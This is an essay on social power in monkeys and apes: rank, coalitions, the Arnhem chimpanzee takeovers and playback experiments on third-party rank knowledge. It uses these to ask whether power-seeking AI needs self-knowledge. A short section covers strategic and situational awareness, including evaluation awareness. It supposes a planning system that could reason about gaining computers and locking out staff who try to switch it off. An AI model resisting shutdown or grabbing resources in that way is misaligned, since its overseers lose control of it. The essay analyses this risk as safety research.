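# Social power in nonhuman primates without reflective self-knowledge, and what it implies for power-seeking AI

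## What does it mean to model power without knowing oneself?

Many monkeys and apes live in groups in which some animals regularly give way to others. An animal in such a group has a better chance of getting food and mates and staying safe if it can tell whom to avoid, whom it might challenge, and who is likely to join a conflict on which side. Several species are good at this. It is much less clear that an animal that handles its rivals well can also think about itself as the one handling them, as people can.

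Chacma baboons, which live in southern Africa, have firm expectations about who outranks whom but apparently do not recognise their own faces. Dorothy Cheney and colleagues found that baboons react more strongly to a recording in which a low-ranking female seems to cow a higher-ranking one than to a plausible exchange, in an experiment described in *Bioacoustic Field Research*. In Scientific American, Thore Bergman, who worked on a later version of the experiment, attributed the reaction to a broken expectation. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, found no sign that wild chacma baboons recognise themselves in a mirror.

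Something similar might be true of machines. Some researchers fear that advanced AI systems will seek power over people, which raises the question of how much such a system would have to understand about itself to do so. Answering it requires care with terms, because "power" and "self-knowledge" each cover several things, and an animal can have some of them without the others.

### Rank, coalitions and social power

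The study of dominance began with Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, who started recording which hens pecked which at the age of ten and published the result as a "pecking order" in 1922. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) reports that biologists have since found some such order in nearly all animal societies. For a while they disagreed over whether dominance belonged to the individual animal or to the relation between two animals. The field settled on the relation, using a definition from a review by Drews. One animal is dominant over another if it consistently wins their repeated clashes and the other normally yields instead of escalating. An animal's dominance rank is its place in the order of who yields to whom in its group.

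A group can have ranks without any member having an idea of them. Paper wasps, for example, have ranks. Strauss and colleagues review several mechanisms, including the winner and loser effects, in which an animal that wins a fight becomes more likely to win the next, and one that loses becomes more likely to lose again. These effects probably cannot produce a strict linear hierarchy alone, but they push a group towards one, and they require only that a fight's outcome have a lasting effect on the animal. A hierarchy alone is therefore poor evidence of political intelligence.

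Power modeling would be better evidence. It means representing who can do what to whom and using that to choose actions. A hen that backs away from one particular hen may need only the memory of having lost to her. A baboon surprised by an exchange it overhears between two others must have more than a memory of its own losses, since the relationship doesn't involve it. But surprise alone doesn't meet the definition, because the animal must also use what it knows when it picks a fight or keeps out of one.

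Power depends on more than rank because animals do not always fight one against one. In a coalition, two or more animals join against a third in a conflict. The most common form, according to *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, is an animal joining a fight already under way to help one side. An alliance is a coalition that recurs or, in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, one that lasts. Both can upset the order of rank. Among yellow and olive baboons, males acting together can sometimes take a female away from a dominant male, as Fischer, Higham and colleagues (2019) report in *Insights into the evolution of social systems and species from baboon studies*. Male chacma baboons do not form alliances.

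We therefore need a wider term, social power, for what these animals compete over. It is the ability to get one's way with others through rank, allies or control of something they want. *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies* (Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues, 2025) reserves "dominance" for power gained by coercion, and uses "leverage" for the bargaining advantage of an animal that holds something others cannot take by force, such as a skill or, in some species, the chance to mate. Leverage seems to matter a good deal. Of 151 primate populations with data on contests between males and females, males won practically all of the contests in only 25. Part of the paper's favoured explanation is that females in many species control their own reproduction, so males have to negotiate. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* likewise lists fighting ability, the likelihood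 of support, control over mating and the history between two animals as things that can decide who wins.

What an animal has to keep track of depends on the society it lives in. Male chimpanzees stay in their birth group for life, while the share of females who do so varies between populations, according to *Female chimpanzees avoid inbreeding even in the presence of substantial bisexual philopatry*. *Chimpanzee females queue but males compete for social status* (Foerster, Franz and colleagues, 2016) showed that males at Gombe in Tanzania rise by beating higher-ranked males, reach their highest rank at roughly 21, and fall again when younger males beat them. Females there mostly wait for places above them to open up.

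In chacma, olive and yellow baboons, females stay in the group they were born in and males leave. A daughter takes the rank just below her mother and above her older sisters, as *Family influences dominance rank in female baboons* reports from the long-running study at Amboseli in Kenya. Much laboratory work relies on macaques, and *The rhesus macaque as a success story of the Anthropocene* (Cooper, Brent and colleagues, 2022) reports that rhesus macaques make up 65% of the nonhuman primates in American research. Macaque daughters also stay and inherit their rank. Males move to new groups, where their rank depends largely on how long they have been there, according to *Evolutionary and biomedical implications of sex differences in the primate brain transcriptome*. This doesn't hold for the whole genus, because male long-tailed macaques do overturn their superiors.

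A female baboon gets most of her rank at birth, and she benefits mostly from knowing about families. A male chimpanzee benefits more from knowing which others fight well and who their friends are.

### Three things that "self-knowledge" runs together

The claim that baboons lack self-knowledge could mean that they don't know their own rank, that they can't recognize their own bodies by sight, or that they can't think about their own minds. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

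Self-position is information about one's own place among others that guides behaviour, whether or not one can reflect on it. A monkey that drops a fig when a superior approaches, but keeps it when a subordinate does, has this kind of information. Baboons probably need it to get through a day, and Cheney and her colleague Robert Seyfarth believe they have it. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who's Who on the Savannah* reports that the baboons they studied recognise their own place in the social network as well as the ranks of others.

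The mirror test measures bodily self-recognition. In the usual version, the mark test, an experimenter puts a mark where the animal can see it only in the mirror and watches whether the animal reaches for the spot on its own body. Chimpanzees often do, but monkeys do not without long training. Ahmad and colleagues summarise the psychologist Robert Mitchell's argument that passing takes two abilities. The animal must grasp that things in the mirror correspond to things outside it, and it must match the body it sees to the body it feels. Neither involves thinking about one's own beliefs or motives. If Mitchell is right, a failure is evidence about how the animal understands bodies and mirrors, and we can infer little from it about the rest of the animal's mind.

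Reflective self-knowledge is the ability to think about oneself or one's own knowledge and motives. An animal can be unsure where food is without noticing that it is unsure, and only the noticing requires this ability. Reflective self-knowledge is closely related to theory of mind, which here means attributing perceptions, knowledge, desires or beliefs to others. When David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in 1978, they also included attributing mental states to oneself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024). Whether either ability requires the other is disputed, so it is safer to treat them separately.

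The philosopher David DeGrazia, in *Animal Self-Awareness*, cuts the matter a little differently, into four types:

- Bodily agential self-awareness is the sense of one's body as distinct from the rest of the world and under one's own control. DeGrazia grants it to reptiles, birds and mammals at least. It is the reason an animal does not try to eat itself.
- Social self-awareness is awareness of one's position within social relationships. He puts an instance of it into English as a thought about another animal being more powerful than oneself, or being an ally who is owed help in a fight, and admits that he does not know what form it takes in a creature without language.
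- Introspective awareness is awareness of one's own mental states, as opposed to merely having them.
- Narrative identity is a conception of one's life as something like a story, with memories, projects and plans. Children seem to acquire it at three or four, and DeGrazia leaves it open whether great apes have it.

Social self-awareness is roughly the same as self-position, except that DeGrazia's term refers to awareness, whereas self-position requires only that the information guide behavior. Introspective awareness and narrative identity are both reflective self-knowledge. Mirror self-recognition doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. It requires more than the bodily sense that a lizard has on this account, but according to Mitchell it falls well short of introspection.

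DeGrazia's essay also complicates the idea of political skill without self-knowledge. He attributes some introspective awareness to monkeys, based on experiments in which they learned to skip the trials they found difficult. If he reads those experiments correctly, "without knowing oneself" cannot mean without any awareness of one's own mind.

A more serious objection comes from DeGrazia, who finds it incoherent to suppose that an animal has an intention it does not recognise as an intention. On this view, a chimpanzee that intends to bring down the top male with a partner's help already knows something about its own mind. Scheming without introspection would then be ruled out before anyone had studied an animal.

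However, this argument depends on what "intention" means. DeGrazia uses the word for a conscious experience concerning what one might do, and he explicitly excludes unconscious dispositions. An animal could have a plan in a weaker sense, in which an inner state represents an outcome and steers behaviour towards it without the animal experiencing that it has a plan. The argument shows at most that conscious planners introspect, and a definition cannot settle whether primates plan consciously.

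### Strategic awareness and situational awareness

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), is concerned with AI systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It defines power, roughly, as whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. This is broader than social power because it includes money and computers. Since power in this sense is useful for so many objectives, a planner might want it as an instrumental goal, that is, as a means to another goal, without caring about it for its own sake.

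Such a planner has strategic awareness, in Carlsmith's sense, if it makes its plans using models broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. As a test, he asks whether the system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans ahead but fails this test because its model of the world covers only the board. Carlsmith adds that strategic awareness comes in degrees.

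Situational awareness usually means an AI model's knowledge that it is a model, how it is trained and evaluated, and which situation it is in now. Some of this knowledge is general, such as how machine learning works, and a system could learn it from textbooks. The rest is self-locating, such as knowing which particular model it is, which company is training it, and what sort of behaviour earns it reward. Recognising that it is being tested is also self-locating knowledge, and is called evaluation awareness.

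A system can have situational awareness without strategic awareness. A chatbot that correctly reports what it is and who trained it, and can tell a test from ordinary use, has situational awareness. But if it makes no plans, it lacks strategic awareness however much it knows about power, because strategic awareness requires using that knowledge to plan.

For the opposite case, suppose a planning program runs a large shipping business. Its model of the world covers customers, rivals, staff, banks, regulators and the controller whose orders the program issues. From this it can work out that more computers would get more parcels delivered, that deliveries would stop if the staff switched the controller off, and how the staff would respond if the controller locked them out. This program could answer both of Carlsmith's questions. Its model need not represent that a training process shaped the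 program, or whether today's orders are real or a rehearsal.

Still, the two properties are not wholly independent. Carlsmith words both of his questions in the first person, and a system that could not identify itself in its own model could not answer them. The shipping program, for example, has an entry for the controller. So strategic awareness seems to need self-position, or something very like it, but how much more it needs is an open question.

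If baboons and other animals pursue power competently without reflecting on themselves, could an AI system do so without explicit situational awareness? This does not necessarily follow, because reflective self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mind, while situational awareness is mostly knowledge of one's circumstances. The primates here are an analogy for the AI system, not for humanity as in the familiar argument that humans control the fate of chimpanzees and so should be careful about building anything cleverer than themselves.

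## How do chimpanzees win and keep high rank?

A male chimpanzee rarely reaches the top of his group by strength alone. The best-known evidence comes from Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, where the primatologist Frans de Waal and his students watched the same males for six years. The colony had four adult males, nine adult females and a growing number of young, and lived on an island of nearly a hectare for eight months of the year.

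De Waal measured rank by the pant-grunt, a greeting that a subordinate gives while lowering its body and looking up. Between any two chimpanzees, only one gives it to the other, so it is more consistent than who wins their fights. By this measure, the top, or alpha, position changed hands four times between 1976 and 1980, and the last change led to a male's death, as de Waal (1986) reported in *The Brutal Elimination of a Rival Among Captive Male Chimpanzees*.

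### Four takeovers at Arnhem Zoo

Yeroen, the oldest male, was alpha at first. In the summer of 1976 the second-ranking male, Luit, stopped pant-grunting to him and began to challenge him with noisy displays. All the adult females sided with Yeroen. Nikkie, a much younger male, helped Luit by opposing the females who came to Yeroen's aid, but never challenged Yeroen himself. Luit also beat females who were close to Yeroen until they began to avoid him, according to the political scientists Peterson and Somit, who retell the story in *Primates, Coalitions and Small Group Politics*. After several months Yeroen gave in to Luit, and later to Nikkie, who therefore also moved up a place.

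Luit then won over almost all the females, but Nikkie was now his rival. Every day they competed to sit with Yeroen and groom him, and each tried to keep the other away. After about a year Yeroen joined Nikkie against Luit, who could not hold off two males fighting together, even with the females' support. Nikkie became alpha, but the females did not back him, so he depended completely on Yeroen.

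Yeroen benefited from this. When either Nikkie or Luit approached a sexually receptive female, Yeroen called on the other for support. In Nikkie's first year as alpha, Yeroen mated nearly twice as often as either of them. Females and young also continued to greet Yeroen submissively more often than they did Nikkie, which de Waal took as a sign that the colony still regarded Yeroen as the most influential male.

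Late in 1978 Luit and Nikkie stopped helping Yeroen against each other, and in Nikkie's second year both mated more often than Yeroen did. Fred Ruoff, one of de Waal's students, counted how often two of the three males displayed together in 1979. Luit and Nikkie were the pair in 14% of these joint displays when no female was receptive and 30% when at least one was.

On 4 July 1980 Luit climbed a tree towards a receptive female. Yeroen screamed at him and held out a hand to Nikkie for support, but Nikkie walked away. Yeroen jumped on Nikkie from behind and bit him in the back. Two days later the three males fought unseen in their night cage. Yeroen and Nikkie came out with badly bitten fingers and toes, and Luit with a single scratch. Nikkie behaved like a beaten animal, and Luit was alpha again, apparently without having fought for it. De Waal's explanation is that only the partnership between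 Yeroen and Nikkie had kept Luit from being alpha. As evidence, he reports that before the fight the two had spent 53% of their time within two metres of each other, about as much as a mother and her juvenile offspring. Afterwards they spent significantly less time close together and supported each other significantly less in conflicts.

Luit's second reign lasted ten weeks. He seemed nervous, and he performed only one of the 19 matings the observers recorded. Yeroen kept trying to sit with Nikkie and screamed when Nikkie walked with Luit. The zoo had begun to separate the males at night, but this became increasingly hard because Luit and Yeroen each grew agitated if the other got into a cage with Nikkie. After about seven weeks, the staff let the males stay together when the males insisted.

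On the night of 12 to 13 September, Luit lost several toes and both testicles. He died the following evening, after more than three hours of surgery. Nikkie was unhurt and Yeroen had only superficial cuts. Since Luit was stronger than Yeroen and at least a match for Nikkie, de Waal inferred that the two had attacked him together. A month later Yeroen was pant-grunting to Nikkie again, and Nikkie went on to have nearly all the matings.

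De Waal compared the killing to a political murder, but wrote that nobody could know whether Yeroen and Nikkie meant to get rid of a rival or lashed out in frustration at the rank they had lost. The small cages gave them the opportunity, although the males had slept there for nearly 800 nights without such a fight. Such killings are rare in any setting. In *Death of the Alpha*, Kaburu, Inoue and Newton-Fisher (2013) knew of only four earlier cases in which adult males killed a male of their own group, one of them inferred.

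### Why the weakest male can be the best ally

If three males have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and allies add their strengths together, any two of them beat the third. In 1956 the sociologist Theodore Caplow worked out which pairs should form in such groups, and Shenoy later put his reasoning into mathematical form in *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (1978). Caplow assumed that everyone wants to control as many of the others as possible. In a winning pair, the stronger partner controls the outsider and his ally, while the weaker partner controls only the outsider.

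| Pair that forms | Strength against the outsider | Others controlled by the male with 5 | by the male with 4 | by the male with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 9 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 and 3 | 8 to 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 and 3 | 7 to 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The strongest male controls both others whichever partner he has, so he will accept either. The middle male controls both others if he joins the weakest male but only one if he joins the strongest, so he will refuse the strongest. The weakest male is therefore in both of the remaining possible pairs. Both of his rivals want him because he is no threat to them inside the partnership.

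Caplow left open which of the two stronger males the weakest should prefer as a partner, since he controls one other male either way. But the weakest has reasons to avoid the strongest. If partners divide what they win in proportion to their strength, he gets three eighths (about 38%) beside the strongest male and three sevenths (about 43%) beside the middle one. That difference is small, and his threat to leave probably matters more. If he stays neutral, the strongest male beats the middle one by 5 to 4. The middle male therefore has to keep him content all the time, whereas the strongest only has to stop him from joining the middle one.

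De Waal calls this "strength is weakness", a phrase from the study of international politics. In his Scientific American essay *Frans de Waal on the human primate*, he applies it to an old male who helped a young challenger to the top and so gained far more leverage than the reigning alpha would have given him.

Caplow's arithmetic fits Arnhem in 1977 if we give Luit a strength of 5, Nikkie 4 and Yeroen 3. Yeroen allied with Nikkie and benefited from it, and when he broke with Nikkie three years later, Luit rose without having to defeat anyone. The arithmetic fits the period in between less well, because Luit and Nikkie each stopped helping Yeroen against the other, and they are the one pair that Caplow's assumptions say won't cooperate. This is probably because Caplow's theory is about control, and two males who disagree about who should rule can still both gain by keeping a third away from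 females. Real strengths also change, as Luit's did when the females switched their support to him.

### Takeovers in the wild

In 1983, Toshisada Nishida described a very similar takeover among wild chimpanzees in the Mahale Mountains of Tanzania. This suggests that the takeover in the zoo didn't happen only because the loser could not leave. Nishida's group had only three adult males by the time of the takeover. Kasonta had been alpha since 1969, Sobongo ranked second and Kamemanfu last.

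According to Peterson and Somit, Sobongo beat Kasonta in a one-on-one fight in April 1976, but Kasonta stayed alpha because Kamemanfu kept supporting him. Kasonta became very attentive to Kamemanfu and sometimes seemed anxious when he lost sight of him. Kamemanfu changed sides several times that spring, and in May Sobongo took over with his backing. Throughout, Kamemanfu kept his access to receptive females, apparently because neither rival could risk driving him away. In late 1977 he went back to Kasonta, who briefly regained the top rank and then disappeared. Nishida suspected that the other two had killed him.

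Kazuhiko Hosaka's *A Rival Yesterday Is a Friend Today* (Pan Africa News, 1995) describes a later power struggle in a neighbouring group at Mahale. In February 1991, the second-ranking male, Kalunde, and a huge younger male, Nsaba, drove out Ntologi, who had been alpha for nearly twelve years. Kalunde became alpha, and his ally Nsaba became his most dangerous rival. Kalunde was safe for a while because Nsaba feared a third male, Shike, and Shike feared Kalunde, so Kalunde could use either of them against the other. Then Shike fell fatally ill, and Nsaba began to challenge Kalunde persistently. In January 1992 Ntologi, who had spent most of a year on the edge of the group, returned and became alpha again.

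Ntologi kept his rank for another three years and three months, and his main ally was Kalunde, the male who had thrown him out. Kalunde was now the weakest of the three, and he had joined the strongest. He occasionally attacked Ntologi together with Nsaba, but he always returned to Ntologi's side before the conflict ended. Hosaka guessed that without Ntologi, Kalunde would have had to face Nsaba. The example with 5, 4 and 3 leaves this out, because it gives the weakest male no reason to fear one rival more than the other. So the weakest male's bargaining position seems to be real, but we can't use it to predict which rival he will join.

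Observers have documented only a few cases in which a coalition brought down an alpha. Two of the fullest accounts, from Arnhem and from Nishida's group, concern groups with four and three adult males respectively, where one male can decide who leads by switching sides. Many wild communities have more males. A group with eleven males contains 165 possible trios, and a male who plays two rivals off against each other still has to deal with eight others.

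### Allies and offspring at Gombe

Gombe National Park has a larger community and decades of records. In *The Social and Reproductive Behavior of Male Chimpanzees in Gombe National Park*, Joseph Feldblum (2017) found that the main community started to divide into subgroups in 1971, around the time three high-ranking males were contesting dominance. By 1973 it was separating into two communities, and over the next four years one of them killed the adult males of the other. The ratio of males to available females was also unusually high in those years, so the contest for rank may not have been the cause.

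*Fitness Benefits of Coalitionary Aggression in Male Chimpanzees* (Gilby, Brent and colleagues, 2013) used 14 years of observations and genetic paternity tests to examine whether allies help an ordinary male. Males who took part in coalitions were more likely to father offspring than other males of similar rank, and more likely to rise in rank. The benefits went to males with high "betweenness", meaning that their coalition partners tended not to form coalitions with one another. Yeroen was in a similar position when he could call on both Luit and Nikkie. According to the publisher's summary, *Male chimpanzees choose their allies carefully* (2012), betweenness was the only one of four measures of coalition behaviour related to both rising in rank and fathering offspring, and the only non-alpha males who fathered offspring were those with the highest betweenness.

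Feldblum divided the years from 1990 to 2011 into two-year periods, with an average of about eleven males in each and coalition data from 1994 onwards. He estimated that a male whose betweenness was two standard deviations above the average would rise by one or two places in rank in a period. A very low-ranking male who groomed others a great deal would rise by about three places. In this analysis, grooming others predicted who fathered offspring, but betweenness did not. The link between betweenness and rank has therefore appeared in two analyses of the same population, while the link between betweenness and offspring is less secure.

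*Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* (Feldblum, Krupenye and colleagues, 2021) examined a larger paternity sample of 56 births at Gombe between 1980 and 2014. Two males had a strong tie if they associated in small parties more than the average pair did that year. Males with one standard deviation more strong ties had 63% higher odds of fathering a given infant (95% confidence interval 19% to 123%), after allowing for age, rank and kinship with the mother. Among males who were not alpha, those with a closer bond with the alpha had 44% higher odds (3% to 102%), independently of how many other ties they had. A bond with the second-ranking male made no detectable difference.

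This last result fits poorly with "strength is weakness", because a subordinate at Gombe seems to do well by befriending the most powerful male, who may let his friends mate. It also suggests that rising in rank helps a male reproduce less than it appears to, unless he becomes alpha. Alphas fathered 20% of the offspring, and males at each rank from second to tenth fathered roughly 7 to 10%. Among males below alpha, rank did not predict fatherhood once the researchers accounted for their bonds. Only 12 of the 36 males who lived to age 16 were ever alpha.

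The statistical evidence is fragile, however, because there were so few births and much depends on how researchers choose to measure friendship. Feldblum and colleagues tried 15 measures of social relationships on the full set of births. Only two improved the prediction, and those two were nearly the same measure. None of the grooming measures did, although grooming had been the best predictor in the 2017 analysis.

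### Females as allies

Females mattered a great deal at Arnhem, where they defended Yeroen in 1976 and then supported Luit. In the wild, females rarely form coalitions with each other, and every adult male outranks them. Bryer, Barnes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Female Affiliation and Status in Semi-Free-Ranging Chimpanzees* that Arnhem had only four adult males, so the females' behaviour might have resulted from the group's make-up. They studied a bigger group, 17 males and 28 females at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda, for two years. Keepers feed these chimpanzees, and the females are on birth control, so the females can socialise without going hungry and have few infants to look after.

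The females at Ngamba spent as much time close to others, and grooming them, as the males did. Observers saw 59 coalitions among adults, and at least one female took part in 43 of them. Coalitions made up 22.9% of the females' attacks on others and 6.5% of the males'. Nine females ranked above at least one of the lowest-ranking males, although no male ever pant-grunted to a female. The Arnhem females' behavior was therefore probably not peculiar to that zoo, and female chimpanzees can form coalitions readily when living together has few disadvantages for them. But about three quarters of the Ngamba coalitions protected or supported an animal that had just been attacked, which takes much less foresight than plotting to bring down an alpha.

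### Is it strategy, and is it politics?

Biologists often use "strategy" for any pattern of behaviour that tends to benefit the animal, whether or not the animal has a plan. The Gombe results support the idea that chimpanzees have strategies in this sense, but provide little evidence about whether they plan. Gilby and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may use what they know about other males' relationships to choose their partners, but add that the behaviour is beneficial whatever the mechanism. Feldblum and colleagues prefer a simpler account, in which a male who befriends as many others as he can will end up with some friends who have little to do with one another, and so will score high on betweenness without aiming to. It is also possible that males already rising in rank attract more partners.

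The Arnhem story is detailed, but it concerns a handful of animals, and much of its force comes from de Waal's wording. He wrote that Yeroen and Nikkie had a "deal", that Yeroen monitored it closely, and that he ended it when Nikkie failed to keep his side. On 4 July, the observers saw a scream, an outstretched hand, a refusal and a bite. An animal that flies into a rage when its usual helper lets it down would do the same, and quite simple rules for choosing allies might produce much of the other behavior he described. Peterson and Somit went much further than de Waal, concluding that a "conscious, deliberate" weighing of costs and benefits appears to guide chimpanzee alliances, even though they noted that others had questioned the reliability of the zoo study.

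In an autobiographical account on Emory University's website, de Waal defended describing the Arnhem males as Machiavellian in his 1982 book *Chimpanzee Politics*. He had been trained to avoid any talk of intentions or emotions in animals, and he thought he was risking his career. But people commonly explain human behavior by intentions and emotions, and he argued that if two closely related species behave alike, it is simpler to explain both in the same way than to invent a separate explanation for each.

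This is a good reason not to assume that chimpanzees are simple machines, but it doesn't show that they plan, because much of human politics is unplanned too. In a Scientific American essay, de Waal writes that fear and resentment push weaker parties together, and he sees the same tendency in people who cheer for the underdog at a match. If this explains the behavior of both species, an ape could help bring down an alpha without having worked out what it would gain.

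"Politics" seems a fair word for how these males compete for power by winning, giving and withdrawing support, but it is misleading if it implies that they are aware of what they are doing, as a politician is. The behavior that required the most mental ability was probably the less dramatic kind, such as when a male broke up a grooming session between two others or grew agitated because they had gone into a cage without him. Jealousy might also explain this, but a jealous chimpanzee must still track who is spending time with whom.

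## What do monkeys and apes know about who outranks whom?

To find a useful ally or avoid an opponent's friends, a monkey or ape needs to know about relations between other animals, which is called third-party knowledge. Observers have trouble detecting this knowledge in ordinary behaviour, because an animal may happen to choose a useful ally for some other reason. Researchers have therefore tested for it since the 1990s by playing monkeys and apes recorded calls that simulate quarrels between other animals.

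### How a playback experiment works

The researchers first learn to recognise the animals in a group and record who gives way to whom. They also record the animals' calls, noting who called and what was happening at the time. They then use a computer to join one animal's threat call to another's submissive call. The result sounds like an ordinary quarrel if the animal making the threat outranks the other. If not, it sounds like a higher-ranking animal submitting to a lower-ranking one, which practically never happens.

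The recorded quarrel also has to be believable. According to *Bioacoustic Field Research*, the loudspeaker should be hidden behind bushes or in tall grass, in the direction of the animals whose calls it will play, and the listener must not be able to see those animals. The listener should be facing a camera, with the speaker off to one side, so that a turn of the head is unmistakable. Researchers can wait days for all these conditions to be met at once. Later, someone who doesn't know which version the animal heard goes through the film frame by frame with the sound off and times how long it looked towards the speaker. Each listener normally hears both versions, in an order that varies from animal to animal. The researchers leave long gaps between trials because primates that discover the trick soon stop responding.

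Longer looks are hard to interpret because animals look longer both at things they don't expect and at things that matter to them, such as the calls of their relatives. These two tendencies can work against each other. If the two versions of a quarrel contain equally striking sounds and listeners still look longer at one, they must have told the versions apart by something they knew about the callers. But we can't infer whether a baboon thinks the rank order has changed or only finds the exchange odd. We can infer even less from equal looks, since an animal can notice a difference and not care about it.

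### Quarrels that break the rules

*The responses of female baboons (Papio cynocephalus ursinus) to anomalous social interactions* (Cheney, Seyfarth and Silk, 1995) describes the experiment with the recording of a low-ranking female who seems to frighten a higher-ranking one. When a dominant female chacma baboon approaches a lower-ranking mother to handle her infant, she often grunts, and the mother sometimes answers with fear barks. The researchers reversed these roles, so that the lower-ranking female seemed to grunt and the higher-ranking one seemed to bark in fear. In the control version, they added grunts from a third female who outranked both, which gave the barks a plausible cause. Listeners responded significantly less strongly to this version.

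This is a good control because it keeps everything odd about the first version. High-ranking females rarely give fear barks, so the sound alone might attract attention, but listeners heard it in both versions and responded less to the one with more callers. Cheney and colleagues' title includes the words "evidence for causal reasoning?", and the question mark seems right. A baboon that has learned which females bark at which others could react this way without any idea of a cause. It would still have to know about pairs of females that don't include itself.

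Primates also know something about one another's families. Vervet monkeys that hear an infant in distress turn their attention to its mother, and long-tailed macaques can match pictures of mothers to pictures of their infants, according to earlier work reviewed in *An understanding of third-party friendships in a tolerant macaque* (Whitehouse and Meunier, 2020). Among baboons, whole families of females rank above or below one another. When two sisters swap places, only one rank relationship changes, but when a family of three females falls below a family of four, twelve change.

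In *Hierarchical classification by rank and kinship in baboons*, Bergman, Beehner and colleagues (2003) tested whether baboons respond differently to rank reversals within a family and between families. They played threat-grunts from one female followed by screams from another, using the calls of 19 adult females. According to the Pennsylvania Gazette, listeners looked for an average of about 1.4 seconds when the quarrel fitted the existing order, 2 seconds when it suggested a reversal within a family, and 4.2 seconds when it suggested a reversal between families. Bergman and colleagues concluded that baboons classify others by rank and kinship at the same time. Sorting the 19 females into families would leave a baboon with much less to remember than learning all 171 pairs separately.

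The difference between 1.4 and 2 seconds was not statistically significant, however, so other interpretations are possible. A baboon that knew both the order of the families and the order within each family should notice both kinds of reversal. The psychologist Derek Penn and colleagues therefore argued in 2008 that the data count against the idea that baboons represent a nested order. Borgeaud, van de Waal and Bshary (2013), in *Third-Party Ranks Knowledge in Wild Vervet Monkeys (Chlorocebus aethiops pygerythrus)*, add that baboons may not keep track of rank within families. Or they may keep track of it but not care much. Cheney told the Gazette that a disruption of the whole hierarchy could affect the listener too. A dispute within another family is unlikely to do so. Under all of these interpretations, the listeners knew which families outranked which.

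Borgeaud and colleagues ran a similar test on 16 female vervet monkeys from three wild groups in South Africa, always using callers two ranks apart. The top-ranking female, for example, heard the third-ranking female threaten the fifth in one trial, and the sixth threaten the fourth in the other. On average, the listeners looked for 2.6 seconds after the ordinary quarrel and 4.25 seconds after the one that reversed the ranks, although three of the 16 looked longer after the ordinary quarrel. If rank made no difference to the monkeys, chance would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time.

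This design has no third caller who could explain the quarrel, so the vervets might have been reacting to a rare sound, the scream of a high-ranking female. Borgeaud and colleagues think this unlikely because listeners did not look longer when the victim ranked higher. The two victims in the example are also only one rank apart. But the two aggressors are three ranks apart, and threats from the sixth-ranking female may well be rarer than threats from the third-ranking female, so the older baboon experiment had the better control.

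Slocombe, Kaller and colleagues (2010), in *Chimpanzees Extract Social Information from Agonistic Screams*, used that kind of control with ten captive chimpanzees in Leipzig. The chimpanzees heard a low-ranking chimpanzee's aggressive screams followed by a higher-ranking one's victim screams. In one version, the researchers played the hoots of a displaying top-ranking male over the screams, which could also explain why the victim was screaming. Eight of the ten looked longer without the hoots, one looked longer with them, and one looked equally long either way. The median looking times were 7.1 seconds without the hoots and 4.1 seconds with them. Unlike female baboons, chimpanzees do not inherit their ranks, so they cannot rely on a family order that stays the same for years.

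### Does a listener use its own rank?

Male baboons also have to keep track of a changing rank order. In Cheney and Seyfarth's study group in Botswana, males swapped ranks once or twice a month. In *Male chacma baboons (Papio hamadryas ursinus) discriminate loud call contests between rivals* (2005), Kitchen, Cheney and Seyfarth played ten of these males the loud "wahoo" calls that competing males exchange. Each male heard one contest between males adjacent in rank and another between males at least three ranks apart. Half the listeners ranked above both callers, and half ranked below both.

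All five higher-ranking listeners looked longer after the contest between males far apart in rank, while the five lower-ranking listeners showed no consistent difference. Kitchen and colleagues attribute this to what each listener had at stake. A contest between unequal males may mean that one of them has suddenly become stronger or weaker, or that they are fighting over something valuable, such as meat or a fertile female. A male who ranks above them might soon have to deal with a new challenger. A male who ranks below both has little to gain or lose if they change places, so he may recognise the difference and ignore it.

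If this is right, a male's own rank affects what he does with information about others, which is a case of self-position. But he need not have compared himself with the two callers. High-ranking male baboons take part in more contests than low-ranking ones, and males compete less when they fall in rank. High rank may therefore come with a bodily state, perhaps hormonal, that makes a male more alert to any sign of trouble. Such a state would carry information about his rank even if he never thought about it. Males from the middle of the order served in both halves of the experiment, which is slight evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out. Seyfarth and Cheney (2000), in *Social awareness in monkeys*, hold that monkeys behave as if they know their own place among others but are not aware of what they know.

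The result is also statistically weak, because even if the type of contest made no difference, all five animals would lean the same way by chance in one experiment out of 16. It would be unwise to rely heavily on this study alone, although it is one of the few that varied the listener's position as well as the callers'.

### From looking to acting

Power modeling requires an animal to use what it knows, and looking at something barely counts as using that knowledge. Joan Silk's 1999 study of captive male bonnet macaques came closer to showing such use. Which males they tried to recruit in a conflict depended on how the possible ally ranked relative to the opponent, even though the males often changed ranks.

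An ally's rank relative to the opponent matters because a simpler rule would often fail. If the fifth-ranking male is fighting the second and follows the rule "ask somebody who outranks me", he can choose the first, third or fourth, but only the first outranks his opponent. Young sooty mangabeys may follow a self-centred rule of this kind, according to earlier research cited in *Chimpanzees modify recruitment screams as a function of audience composition* (Slocombe and Zuberbühler, 2007).

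Slocombe and Zuberbühler looked for evidence that wild chimpanzees in Uganda's Budongo Forest use something better than this rule. They analysed 84 bouts of screaming from 21 victims of aggression. Victims that the aggressor had hit or chased gave longer and higher-pitched screams than victims that faced only threats and displays. If the party also included at least one animal that ranked at least as high as the aggressor, victims of these severe attacks screamed as though the attack were worse than it was. Their screams lasted 0.58 seconds on average, compared with 0.39 seconds when no such animal was there. Victims of mild aggression hardly changed their screams when such an animal was present.

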